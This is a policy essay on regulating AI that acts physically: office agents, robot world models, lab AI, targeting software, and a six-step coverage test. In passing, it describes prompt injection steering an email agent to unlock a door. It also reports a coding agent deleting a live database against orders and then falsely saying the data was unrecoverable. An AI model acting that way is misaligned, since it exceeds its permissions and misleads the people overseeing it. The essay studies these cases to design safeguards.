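Suppose a company uses a software agent to book meeting rooms and answer email. The facilities manager also lets it adjust the heating and ventilation to save energy. The agent still runs on a distant server, but it can now control fans, valves and perhaps door locks. If it reads the temperature and adjusts the heating in response, it is part of a closed physical loop.

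Whether such an agent is dangerous depends on its permissions. An agent that can set offices to between 18°C and 24°C can do little harm if the building's own controller enforces the range. If the same agent can turn off the ventilation in a chemistry laboratory, it could poison someone. If it reads email, a stranger could send it a message with hidden instructions to unlock the loading dock. Researchers call this prompt injection, and *LEASH* notes that they have studied it widely in agents based on language models.

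The company could assess each of the agent's permissions by the worst thing the agent could do with it, and enforce the limits in the building's controller, where a misled agent can't change them. Applying robot rules to everything the agent does, including its email, would make little sense. If the agent's failure could endanger people, EU law might treat the agent as a safety component.

**A world model used only to train robots.** A world model generates or predicts physical environments. A developer could use one to create thousands of simulated wards where the lifting robot can practice. According to EconoTimes, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as a simulation engine that helped speed up the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5.

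Such a model's mistakes can persist in the robot's behavior, even though the model never sends a command to the finished robot and could be switched off before the first patient arrives. If simulated patients never flinch, the robot may not learn to respond when a real one does. Stanford Law School warns that simulations may simplify friction, visibility, sensor noise or human movement. It asks developers to record the simulation versions and assumptions behind their evidence and to test performance against real-world data.

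Real-world data matters most when a developer uses the same world model for both training and testing. A robot that learned to walk on simulated floors with unrealistic grip would pass a test that simulated the same floors. An inaccurate world model does not injure anyone directly, but it can cause errors in every robot developed with it. It therefore needs accuracy checks and a record of where developers used it, but no emergency stop. If the robot also consults the world model while planning a lift, the model becomes part of the working system and must respond within that system's time limits.

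An AI that plans experiments for an automated laboratory chooses the chemicals, amounts and temperatures. Machines carry out the experiment, and the AI uses the results to plan the next one. This is a closed loop even if each round takes a day. At that pace a chemist has plenty of time to review every plan, and if the chemist does, the AI is an advisory system. But if the AI produces 200 plans a night, reviewing each one for a minute takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the laboratory may soon approve them in batches or stop reviewing them.

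The danger from laboratory machines lies mostly in what they mix, so limiting their speed and force does little to reduce it. A slow arm using little force can still pour acid into bleach and release chlorine gas. More useful safeguards are a list of permitted chemicals and combinations, a maximum volume, and a heater with its own temperature cutoff. Some of this equipment could fall under the EU Machinery Regulation's exclusion for certain laboratory machines. Even if a scope clause based on mechanical movement covered the laboratory, it would miss the main hazard.

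### Singapore's two approaches

Singapore approaches device control through its guidance on software agents and its work on robot standards. The guidance on agents, which *The Authority Resolution Framework* describes, fits the office agent well, because limiting an agent's permissions and requiring human approval make sense whatever hardware it controls.

Work on robots defines embodied AI in terms of the machine. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), for example, uses the term for AI built into equipment that senses its surroundings, makes decisions and acts on them, such as robots, autonomous vehicles and intelligent machines. The lifting robot clearly qualifies, but the office agent may not, because it is unclear whether an ordinary ventilation system connected to a distant agent counts as an intelligent machine.

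The white paper identifies five areas where standards are missing, but sets no binding rules. It is based on a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. The areas are data governance and privacy, AI safety and reliability in enterprise systems, workplace safety, the ability of different systems to work together, and certification for quality and procurement. Some of these also apply to software without a body, though workplace safety would have little relevance to a chatbot.

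Data governance problems change when an AI system has a body. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore point out that a robot's perception, decisions and actions are closely linked, so poor data handling can become a safety problem as well as a privacy problem. Several organizations often share one robot's data and handle it differently, which can make it unclear who is legally accountable after an accident.

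The paper lists its intended readers as policymakers, standards bodies, robot manufacturers and integrators, facility owners, and large users. Integrators are companies that combine models, hardware and controls into a working system. The list omits developers of general-purpose models, even though one of them may have trained the model that plans a robot's actions.

### The developer or the integrator

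People disagree about which of these companies should be mainly responsible for showing that a robot is safe. The argument for the integrator is that nobody can judge a robot's safety from its model alone. Stanford Law School notes that the position of a sensor, the weight of a load or a delay can change the consequences of the same model output. *ARC* similarly notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behavior but can't certify a whole system or establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. The developer of a general model doesn't know how strong the robot's arms are or which patients it will lift.

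Google DeepMind's terms for ER 2 also place much of this responsibility on its customers. The terms bar customers from using its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A hospital that used ER 2 in the lifting robot would probably break these terms. However, the model works just as well for a customer who ignores them, so they protect the company more than the patient.

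The opposing argument is that integrators can't vouch for a model they can't examine. Feakins and colleagues describe how a carmaker could once require a supplier to follow good practice from data collection through testing. But a carmaker that uses another company's language model can often only add monitoring and written instructions. Relying on a model to follow instructions about its own safety has been compared to "a fox guarding the henhouse".

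Another reason to involve developers is to avoid duplicated work. If a model can identify a danger when asked about it but fails to avoid it when controlling a machine, every integrator that uses the model would have to discover the flaw separately, and none could correct it in the model itself. The developer could test for it once and might fix it for all of them.

The two arguments concern different faults, so they support different duties. Developers should test behavior that is likely to appear in many robots, using tests in which the model acts. They should also tell customers about known weaknesses and coming updates. Integrators should test the complete robot and install limits that work even when the model is wrong. Integrators that retrain an action model for a new task should repeat the safety tests, because LBJ-Bench found that such training can increase harm.

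Stanford Law School recommends assigning these duties before deployment, through agreements that cover access for testing, technical documents, notice of updates, cooperation after incidents and the authority to suspend operation. It also recommends making one party clearly responsible for the system in use, and argues that the organization deploying the system must judge whether the risks are acceptable, even when the supply chain is complicated. This is sensible for an injured patient, who shouldn't have to work out which of five companies made the mistake. But it is fair to the hospital only if suppliers must give the hospital the information it needs.

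The office agent is a harder case because it may have no professional integrator. The facilities manager who connected it to the ventilation became the integrator, possibly with a few clicks and without realizing it. The agent's developer may not know about the connection, and the manager may not know what the agent could do with it. The company that makes the building's controller is in a better position to limit the risk, because it decides which commands outside software can send and could make the riskiest ones unavailable until a qualified person enables them.

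## Where rules for physical AI should and should not apply

The company that makes a building's controller can block dangerous commands from an office agent, but it may not do so unless a rule requires it. People disagree about what kind of rule that should be. A government could write separate rules for AI that acts on the physical world, or it could apply one set of rules to all AI and make them stricter as the risk rises. Or it could apply each rule to every system that performs a certain function, such as setting a drug dose, whether or not the system has a body.

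### Separate rules for physical AI

Supporters of separate rules argue that lawmakers wrote most AI rules for other problems. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, traces existing frameworks to concerns about online harms and model outputs, such as biased answers and misinformation. Such rules do little to help an inspector determine how hard a robot can hit someone. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that there are few comprehensive legal or safety frameworks specific to humanoids and service robots. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Shaoshan Liu asks whether states can develop ways to check compliance as fast as companies deploy the machines.

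*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey, gives examples of what can go wrong with physical AI. A former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI alleged in a lawsuit that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. In San Francisco, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because its software misjudged the situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is normally safe, so it takes experience with vehicles to see how it could injure someone, and an agency that mostly reviewed chatbots might never ask about it.

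This is a good argument for specialist inspectors and extra duties, but a weaker one for a separate body of law. The survey describes governing physical systems as an extension of ordinary AI governance. For a self-driving car, it would leave limits on data collection largely as they are, extend accountability to cover injuries, and add certification of safety functions. Perlo and colleagues, who also want new rules for embodied AI, warn that the EU's AI and machinery rules already overlap in "confusing and tangled" ways. They also call "embodied AI" partly a marketing term that sets recent products apart from older robots.

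Some of the proposed duties make sense whether or not a system has a body. Speakers at a Singapore summit that MLex covered in May favored continuous testing and monitoring over one-time certification. Grab, which is piloting delivery robots there, tests them in simulation and then in small numbers before it deploys hundreds. A news recommender also changes with use, so its maker has much the same reason to keep monitoring it.

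China has gone a long way toward treating robots separately, at least in its technical standards. A draft from its industry ministry, open for comment until September 23, proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that they would cover methods for grading a robot's capabilities, unique identifiers, safety, ethics and social impact. In October, Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that China's market regulator had approved six national standards. One of them, on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, is labeled "GB/T", which means it is recommended, not mandatory.

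A third agency plans standards for the data that trains robots. *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven companies had asked for them ten days earlier. The companies want standards because good training data is scarce. By one Chinese estimate, a general model for robots needs about 10 million hours of real training data, but at most 1 million hours of high-quality data exist worldwide.

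Much of this work is industrial policy. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an official forecast well above other forecasts of worldwide shipments, though production and shipments aren't the same thing. Common standards help an industry grow that fast, and some would also help safety. For example, investigators could use unique identifiers to trace a robot after an accident. Xinhua reports that the draft defines humanoids partly by their "human-like forms". That definition makes sense for standards on hands and joints, but a safety law that used it would leave out robot dogs and the dosing program wired to a pump.

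### One set of rules, graded by risk

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a single set of rules for all AI. Its main advantage is that a company can't escape the rules by changing a system's form. If a technician connects a chatbot to a hospital's lifting robot, the system may move to a stricter grade, but the developer, the hospital and the regulator can keep using the same definitions. Grading also lets regulators compare very different harms. The Act regulates a program that ranks job applicants more strictly than a farm robot's crop forecasts, which seems right even though only the farm robot has a body.

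Roel Dobbe's view of system safety also supports a broad scope, because an office program can fail for the same organizational reasons as a robot.

The weakness of a single set of rules is that duties broad enough to cover every system are vague. A duty to manage risk, for example, doesn't specify how far from a person a warehouse robot must stop. The EU faced a version of this problem with machinery, and its July 2026 amendment kept a common rule for deciding which machinery AI is high-risk but left the detailed requirements to machinery law. A single set of rules therefore tends to end up with separate chapters for particular products. It then differs from a separate regime mainly in using one test for what counts as high-risk.

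### Rules that follow the function

Parviz Shariff, an independent researcher, argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that rules on who may decide need not distinguish hardware from software. For each kind of decision, the framework records who acts, what they do, what they do it to, in what setting and on what justification. It also scores how far actual practice has drifted from the official arrangement. The same kind of record could show that factory staff have informally changed a robot's certified safety settings to meet a production target, or that a former sales director still decides which customers get discounts.

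Shariff presents no new evidence on physical AI and has not yet tested the method for measuring drift. The framework also leaves out a large part of safety, because a robot fully authorized to lift a patient can still drop them. The hospital needs to know the limits of the motors as well as who approved the lift.

Other rules based on function have been used more in practice. The US test for clinical software depends partly on whether a professional can check the basis for a recommendation. EU rules require a kill function for trading programs, even though these have no machinery. Jack Balkin's view that a definition should depend on its purpose supports this approach, because a rule against unchecked drug doses can cover both a pump that delivers the drug and a program whose instructions nurses follow.

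This approach creates uncertainty for manufacturers, who need to know their duties while they are still designing a product. The product's function can change after the sale. For example, a program that advises nurses on doses may effectively be setting them within months if the nurses stop checking its advice. Separate rules for robots are easier to apply, since an inspector can usually see whether a product is a robot.

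### Software that recommends targets

A rule that applies only to machines acting alone can leave out software that is just as deadly. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from their expert group, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. People should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly by learning during use.

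A program that only recommends targets falls outside this description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that decision support software is not an autonomous weapon where a human makes the decision. The laws of war still apply, because they cover all means and methods of warfare (ICRC, *Frequently asked questions*). But the draft's more specific measures do not apply. One of these calls for reducing automation bias, which could easily affect an officer who approves a program's suggestions.

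In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts had to examine targets independently. If the officers were right, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them mistakes. Twenty seconds is too short for an independent check, so officers who routinely approved the program's recommendations would in effect be letting it choose the targets.

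Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two technologies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the peace research institute SIPRI, including how each shapes human decisions about force. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the weapons campaign group Article 36, proposes rules for AI-based targeting. Under these rules, AI could not be the primary basis for a life-and-death decision, and states would have to disclose which targeting functions they use and any resulting harm.

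Broader wording also causes problems. On September 4, 2026, the expert group adopted a new description, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and attack a target. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari considers a network in which different sensors and programs contribute to each attack. Any of them might count as part of a weapon just because it could contribute, and states might then have to review the legality of equipment that isn't a weapon. An earlier draft required components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station if a missile battery could operate without its data. The group's chair said that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Neither version clearly covers a program that suggests targets if a person has to approve each one.

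No treaty on these weapons is close. By March 2026, more than 70 states wanted to negotiate from the draft, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. On November 21, a conference of the existing treaty's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. These talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

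Other efforts have also fallen short. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that in February China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a declaration on military AI. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new UN forum on military AI, which could be a better place to discuss targeting software because it isn't limited to autonomous weapons.

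Companies' terms can leave the same gap. Varella reports that Anthropic barred fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight, and that OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War reportedly says its system won't "independently direct autonomous weapons" where human control is required. As Varella describes them, neither restriction would stop a model from recommending targets to an officer.

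### Household devices and ordinary analytics

Rules can also be far too broad. Rules for every closed loop with a physical effect would cover thermostats and any washing machine that weighs its load and adjusts the cycle as it runs. Electrical safety rules already deal with a washing machine's main dangers, which are shocks, leaks and fires.

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 inspector-days a year, and companies submit 1,000 AI products, 20 of which could seriously injure someone. If inspectors divide their time equally, each product gets one day. If the rules cover only those 20, each gets 50 days. The regulator doesn't know in advance which 20 they are, so it needs a quick way to screen out the rest.

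A product's appearance is a poor guide to which rules should apply to it. A robot vacuum cleaner and a robotic lawn mower may navigate with similar software, but the vacuum cleaner might bump into an ankle, while the mower's blades could badly injure a child. Unlike a rule for all mobile robots, a rule graded by the severity of possible injury would distinguish between them.

Rules based on function can have the same problem with ordinary analytics. A supermarket's program might forecast bread sales, place the order and use the next day's sales to improve its forecasts. It acts without approval and works in a closed loop, but its mistakes normally lead to empty shelves or stale bread. A rule for every program that "acts autonomously" would cover it for no good reason.

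Rules that cover too much also delay machines that could help people. *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*, by Bracy, describes an industrial plan that the European Commission received on November 30. The plan estimates that the health sector is short of about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives, and suggests robots for work such as patient handling. If unnecessary paperwork delays a good lifting robot by a year, nurses keep hurting their backs in the meantime. But the shortage is also a reason to test the robot well, because an understaffed ward has fewer people to notice when the robot fails.

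### Harms that rules for robots would not prevent

A chatbot left out of the rules for physical AI can still be unsafe. In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old patient who had asked ChatGPT about replacing table salt and then used sodium bromide instead for three months. The patient developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in the hospital. The doctors couldn't see the original conversation, but when they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it mentioned bromide and gave no specific health warning.

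Tests of how a chatbot answers health questions might have helped this patient, as might rules requiring clear warnings on medical information, but an emergency stop would not have.

Some harms build up over many conversations, as in the lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, addresses this kind of risk. Companies must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time for a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

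Ordinary consumer law can handle some simpler cases. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Software agents do a different kind of damage because they can change records without a person first reading their output. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The investor Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had told it to make no changes. The agent's messages wrongly stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

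That separation protected the database much as a fence protects workers from a factory robot. Suitable rules for agents can require such separation, narrow permissions, backups that the agent can't delete, and human approval for major changes, all without mentioning a body. If an agent discloses personal data, data protection law and its duties to report breaches apply whether or not the agent has a body.

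### A six-step test

The criteria from physical AI can be combined into a test that a regulator could apply to any system:

1. **Physical effect.** Could the output lead to injury or physical damage, whether a machine or a person carries it out? If not, the rules for physical AI don't apply.
2. **Severity.** Could a failure kill or seriously injure someone, or do damage on a similar scale, despite safeguards that work separately from the system? If not, ordinary product rules are enough.
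3. **Reversibility.** Would people normally find and correct the error before it did lasting harm? If so, only duties to monitor the system and correct its errors apply.
4. **Authority to act.** The rules apply in full if equipment carries out the output or people follow it as a command. They apply in part if people make a real decision but miss many mistakes. They don't apply if people have the time and means to check the output, and reliably do so.
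5. **Deadline.** Could harm occur before a person had time to notice, decide and act? If so, the system needs automatic limits, and its maker can't rely on a supervisor.
6. **Feedback.** Do the results of one output influence the next? If so, evaluators have to test the system over many steps, in surroundings that react to it.

Deadlines and feedback come last because they affect which safeguards and tests a system needs, not whether the rules cover it. Severity comes early to exclude systems like thermostats before anyone has to consider their feedback loops.

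Full application means that every duty relevant to the equipment applies, such as hazard analysis, independent limits, incident reports and control of changes. Limits on force, for example, apply only to machines that exert force. Partial application can mean that fewer duties apply, or that the full duties apply to only some of a system's functions.

For example, the dosing program that advises a nurse reaches step 4, because a wrong dose can kill and nobody can reliably undo it. Suppose the hospital plants 40 wrong doses in simulated cases. If nurses catch 30, they are a useful but imperfect safeguard, and the rules should apply in part. The program's maker would have to analyze the hazards and keep measuring how many mistakes nurses catch. If nurses catch only 4, the program should meet nearly the same standard as one wired to a pump. A regulator would have to set the cutoff between these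 results, based partly on how often the program is wrong.

The table applies the test to eleven systems. "Separate rules" here means rules limited to robots and similar machines, unless the entry states otherwise.

| System | Application | Main reason | Where the positions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting robot | Full | It can drop a patient | They agree on coverage |
| Dosing program wired to a pump | Full | Nobody reviews the dose | Separate rules could miss it |
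| Dosing program that advises a nurse | Partial | Nurses catch some mistakes | Separate rules leave it out; graded rules may treat it as high-risk however well nurses check |
| Traffic signals that can shorten crossing times | Full | People follow them as commands | Separate rules could miss them |
| Robotic lawn mower | Full | Its blades can maim | They largely agree |
| Learning thermostat with a separate heat cutoff | None | A failure is unlikely to hurt anyone | Separate rules for all closed loops would cover it |
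| Office agent that also controls laboratory ventilation | Partial | Only the ventilation can poison someone | Graded rules might cover the whole agent; rules based on function would cover the ventilation |
| Targeting program whose suggestions officers approve in seconds | Full, through weapons law | The officers can't check them | Separate rules for autonomous weapons leave it out, and the EU's graded rules exempt military use |
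| Chatbot that explains how to lift | None | Nurses usually have time and training to check | Graded rules could still require it to disclose that it is AI |
| Automated trading router | None | It causes financial loss | Rules based on function might treat it like a robot |
| Bread forecast | None | Its errors waste bread | They agree, if function rules are narrow |

Whether the rules should cover the trading router depends on what they are for. A rule based only on speed and permanence would cover it, but the six-step test leaves it out because the first step is about physical harm. Leaving it out is reasonable where financial regulators already require order limits and a way to shut the program off. A country without such requirements should write them specifically for trading firms, because their inspectors need to know more about markets than about machinery.

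The manufacturer can answer most of the questions before a sale, but the organization using the system has to help with step 4, because the answer depends on its staff. Both have a reason to choose answers that give them fewer duties, so they should have to support their answers with evidence, such as how often a separate cutoff fails. They should also have to repeat the test when the system gets a new tool or permission.
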